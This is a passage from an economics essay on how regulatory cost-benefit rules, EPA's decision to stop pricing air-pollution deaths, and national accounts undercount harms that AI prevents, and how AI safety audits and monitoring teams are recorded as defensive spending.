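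Practice often falls short of the guidance. Robinson notes that analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates, and that some do not quantify the benefits at all.

The Biden administration updated Circular A-4 in November 2023. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) required OMB to revoke the update and restore the 2003 version. One effect was to change the discount rate, which sets how much a future benefit is worth today, from 2% back to 3% and 7%. At $14.2 million per death avoided, preventing one death 20 years from now is worth $9.6 million today at 2%, $7.9 million at 3% and $3.7 million at 7%. A rule that costs $6 million and prevents that death would pass at 2% or 3% and fail at 7%. This matters for safer cars because their benefits arrive slowly, as old cars wear out.

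The same order limits the cost of regulations without regard to their benefits. An agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten to repeal, and the cost of new rules in fiscal 2025, net of repeals, had to be well below zero. OMB sets each agency's allowance for later years. Under such a cap, it matters whether a saving counts as a lower cost or as a benefit. Suppose a braking rule costs car makers $500 million a year, saves $400 million of repairs and prevents injuries valued at $1.6 billion. The rule's cost under the cap would be $100 million if the repair savings are subtracted from it, and $500 million if they count as a benefit.

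| $ million a year | Saved repairs count as a benefit | Saved repairs count as a lower cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 500 | 100 |
| Benefit | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Net benefit | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Amount that uses up the cap | 500 | 100 |

Robinson points out that the choice of category doesn't change the net benefit, and she recommends categorizing consistently. But under the cap, the choice determines whether the agency has to find $500 million or $100 million of savings elsewhere. Repealing the regulation would count as a saving of the same size, although the country would lose $1.5 billion a year.

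### When an agency stops pricing the benefits

In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine-particle pollution. It made the change in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on gas turbines. The agency's 2024 proposal for the rule had valued those benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

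EPA argued that its earlier figures gave "a false sense of precision". It still estimates emissions, and it plans to resume assigning dollar values to the benefits when its models are good enough. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) said, "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effects on health.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA has published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades. They also found that the turbine analysis includes only six lines on the uncertainty of its cost estimates, yet still gives those costs in dollars. Their second point is stronger, because uncertainty is a reason to publish a wide range for both costs and benefits. If an agency gives a dollar figure for the cost and none for the deaths avoided, readers who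 compare the two will tend to treat the missing figure as zero.

Hubbell and Krupnick report that avoided deaths from these two pollutants made up most of the benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades. For its 2024 standard on fine particles, EPA estimated up to $77 of health benefits for every dollar spent. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that the agency may leave out health benefits again as it tries to roll back that standard and others. The law sometimes bars an agency from basing its decision on benefit totals, but they are still a large part of how it justifies the decision to the public.

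Faster deregulation also leaves outsiders less opportunity to point out benefits that a repeal would end. According to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025), OMB now aims to review deregulatory actions within 14 or 28 days and has told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without first asking for public comment.

EPA's decision doesn't apply to road safety, where the value of a statistical life remains in use. But it shows that a government can stop counting a benefit that economists know how to estimate.

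### Public AI projects and the price of AI firms

Suppose a ministry has $100 million for one AI project. Sales software for shops would raise GDP by $150 million. A system that catches wrong doses in hospitals would raise GDP by $40 million and prevent pain and early deaths valued at another $300 million. If the ministry follows a growth strategy that ranks projects by productivity, it will choose the sales software, although the hospital system is worth more than twice as much.

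A ministry that needs revenue, for example to fund pensions, could still defend the sales software. At a tax rate of 30%, the software brings in $45 million, compared with $12 million from the hospital system. But the productivity ranking does not show what the projects are worth to people.

Investors face a simpler version of the problem, because only revenue can pay them back. Suppose a fraud detector prevents $10 million of losses a year, of which the bank would otherwise bear $2 million and its customers $8 million. The bank will pay at most $2 million a year for the detector. If a new law makes the bank refund its customers in full, the bank gets the whole benefit and would pay up to $10 million a year. The company that makes the detector could then be worth five times as much, even though its technology hasn't improved.

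Nordhaus found that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, so an investor would be wrong to treat the $172 billion estimate of what AI is worth to its American users as future revenue. A government that judges an AI safety company by its share price would underestimate the company's value, because the price leaves out nearly everything that customers and third parties gain.

### Two misuses and the symmetry rule

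AI can halve harms that households bear, such as crashes of family cars, without changing output per hour, so critics are wrong when they treat flat productivity as proof that AI is worthless. They have a better case on harms that businesses bear, such as scrap, breakdowns and shoplifting. Large savings there should raise measured productivity, and if it stays flat for years after most firms have adopted AI, the savings were probably small.

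Promoters of AI are wrong to cite benefits that nobody can check. A useful claim includes the harm, its original size and data showing that it fell. Suppose a company says that AI already prevents $500 billion a year of harm on US roads. Anyone could reject that claim without a new measure of welfare, because $500 billion is more than a third of the cost of all US crashes in 2019, and Waymo's cars have covered only a tiny share of American miles.

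An estimate of AI's value should count its hidden benefits and hidden harms alike, using the same prices and the same standard of evidence. Suppose AI fraud checks save a bank's customers worry and lost time valued at $300 million a year. Over the same year, scams written with AI cause them $180 million of worry and lost time, and wrongly blocked payments cause another $40 million. The net benefit is $80 million. A promoter who counted only the benefits would report a gain of $300 million, and a critic who counted only the harms would report a loss of $220 million.

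Robinson suggests a similar rule for regulation, in which analysts put side effects in the same category as the effect they offset. If a medicine prevents 100 cases of an illness and causes 10 bad reactions, both belong under benefits, with the reactions counted as negative.

The rule also covers prices. A common price for a life makes it harder for anyone to pick the figure that suits their argument. The Consumer Product Safety Commission gave a similar reason when it stopped doubling the value it assigns to children's lives. The Federal Register notice says that a flat multiplier can make an agency appear to exaggerate benefits to get the result it wants. It also says that the commission must now follow OMB's guidance, which the commission had earlier said didn't bind it as an independent agency.

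EPA's change makes the rule harder to apply to AI. Gas turbines supply part of the electricity for data centres, and their fumes contribute to the deaths that EPA no longer prices. An analyst who counts the lives that driverless cars save but not the lives that the turbines shorten breaks the rule, even if both choices follow official practice.

### Who loses income

The money that AI saves on defensive work is somebody's income. In 2019 Americans spent about $194 billion on property damage, medical care, insurance administration, lawyers and emergency services because of crashes. If crashes fell by 80%, that spending would fall by about $155 billion a year:

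- $92 billion less for garages, parts makers and sellers of replacement cars
- $25 billion less for hospitals, doctors and other medical care
- $24 billion less for insurers' administration
- $13 billion less for legal services
- $1 billion less for emergency services.

The saving from driverless cars comes to about $470 a year for each American. That is large in total but easy for one person to overlook, while a body-shop owner could lose most of their business. Garages and injury lawyers therefore have more reason to lobby against driverless cars than passengers have to lobby for them.

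How much income insurers lose depends on how they price their services. If an insurer keeps a quarter of each premium for its own costs and profit, and competition holds that share steady, halving premiums halves the amount it keeps. Lawyers may keep some of their work, because a driverless car crash can lead to a claim against the company that built or ran the car.

National totals can hide individual workers' losses. A 55-year-old claims handler who takes a job at half the pay has lost a great deal, even if GDP recovers. Governments can retrain such workers or replace part of their lost wages for a few years. They would have to fund this by taxing recorded income, because most of the benefit of safer roads brings in no tax.

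### AI safety work as defensive spending

Some defensive spending exists because of AI. On 3 December 2026 the White House met six signatories of its AI accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models (Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. The accord isn't binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

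Suppose an AI company sells $1 billion of services a year and buys $300 million of inputs, so its value added is $700 million. It then pays an auditor $10 million. The fee is intermediate spending, so the company's value added falls to $690 million. If the auditor buys no inputs of its own, its value added rises by $10 million. Their combined value added is unchanged, but GDP is lower by whatever the auditors would have added in other jobs.

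Paying an internal team $20 million a year in wages reduces a company's profit but doesn't change its value added, because value added includes wages. How the team's work is counted in GDP depends on what the team does.

| Safety work | How the accounts record it | GDP, if the staff come from other productive jobs |
|---|---|---|
| External audit | Input to the AI company | Lower |
| Internal team that watches models in use | Cost of running the company, with no output of its own | Lower |
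| Internal team that does research or writes monitoring software for years of use | Investment, valued at cost | About the same |
| Government testing institute | Final spending, valued at cost | About the same |

An engineer's work can count as a cost when she reviews a model's behaviour but as investment when she writes a tool to do the review. This gives a company or country that cares about measured output a small incentive to prefer the tool, regardless of which prevents more harm.

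The benefits are harder to record than the costs. If the audits cost the industry $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident from 0.10% to 0.07%, they prevent an expected $300 million in losses a year and are worth having. But in nearly every year, the accounts would show the $200 million cost and no accident. Experience couldn't confirm the estimate either, because even without audits there would be about a 90% chance of going a century with no such accident.

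People who promote AI safety work can also make claims that nobody can check, so the symmetry rule applies to them too. Spending on safety work shows how much effort went in but not how much security it produced, as Nordhaus and Tobin argued about defence. A better test would be to plant known faults in a model and count how many the auditor finds. Companies need the safety team and the auditor only because of their models, so estimates of AI's value should subtract the cost of both.

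### What the 2025 accounts change

The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts improves how countries record AI, but does much less to measure the harm that AI prevents. A United Nations resolution of June 2025 recommended the new edition as the international standard but set no dates for adopting it. Countries are aiming to adopt it in 2029 or 2030, so most national figures this decade will follow the older rules.

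The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA) lists AI as a separate item within software. That will show how much firms invest in AI systems they own, but it will leave out a bank's subscription to a fraud detector, which will still count as an input. Data also becomes an asset, a change that *2025 SNA / BPM7* (Tebrake 2026) presents as a response to demand from users of the statistics. Statisticians will generally value data at what it cost to produce. If a bank spends $10 million preparing its fraud records, the accounts will include $10 million whether the records help stop $5 million of fraud or $500 million.

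The greater emphasis on net domestic product will help with business machines that last longer, but not with family cars.

The edition also has a new chapter on well-being. A draft of it, the United Nations' *Measuring well-being*, sorts the subject into three groups. The first contains income, consumption and wealth from the main accounts. The second contains things that statisticians can link to the accounts, such as unpaid housework. The third contains life expectancy, crime and people's own reports of how they feel. The chapter leaves out the third group because the accounts measure the output of economic activity rather than its outcomes. Most of what AI prevents belongs in that group, so the chapter gives countries no method for counting it.

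Johnston, a former United Nations statistician, writes in *Beyond GDP* (2026) that the revision changes little at the centre of the accounts except household income and consumption. He wants governments to publish a new total beside GDP, made up of household disposable income plus the value of public services such as health care. This total would describe living standards better than GDP in most respects, but it would count treating an injury as a gain in income. If a public hospital gives a child a $50,000 operation after a crash, the total adds $50,000 to the household's income, so the family looks richer than it would have if the crash had been prevented.

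### Dashboards and satellite accounts

In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, United Nations members asked for a small set of indicators to complement GDP, and the Secretary-General appointed an expert group to propose them. The set could include avoided harm directly, as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals already do with road deaths. But indicators alone don't determine how much GDP a country should give up for fewer deaths, so a minister choosing between the sales software and the hospital system would still need prices.

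A satellite account, like the one the United States publishes for health, could supply estimates of the harm and defensive spending that AI prevents, without changing GDP. An account for road safety could start from the official study of crash costs.

| Line in a road safety account | US crashes, 2019 ($ billion) | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost quality of life, unpaid work and time in traffic | 1,092 | Safety regulators |
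| Lost paid work and disruption to employers | 79 | Finance ministry |
| Repairs, treatment, insurance, lawyers and emergency services | 194 | Finance ministry and the industries affected |
| Spending on prevention | No figure | Anyone judging the net gain |
| New harms from the technology | No figure | Anyone judging the net gain |

Keeping the lines separate would let a finance ministry ignore the $1,092 billion when it forecasts tax receipts, and let a regulator include it when it decides on braking rules. Filling the two empty lines, which the symmetry rule requires, would mean separating the price of a braking system from the price of a car and recording crashes that the software causes. The account would also have to come out every year. The crash study appeared in 2023 with figures for 2019, before Waymo's cars had driven most of their miles.
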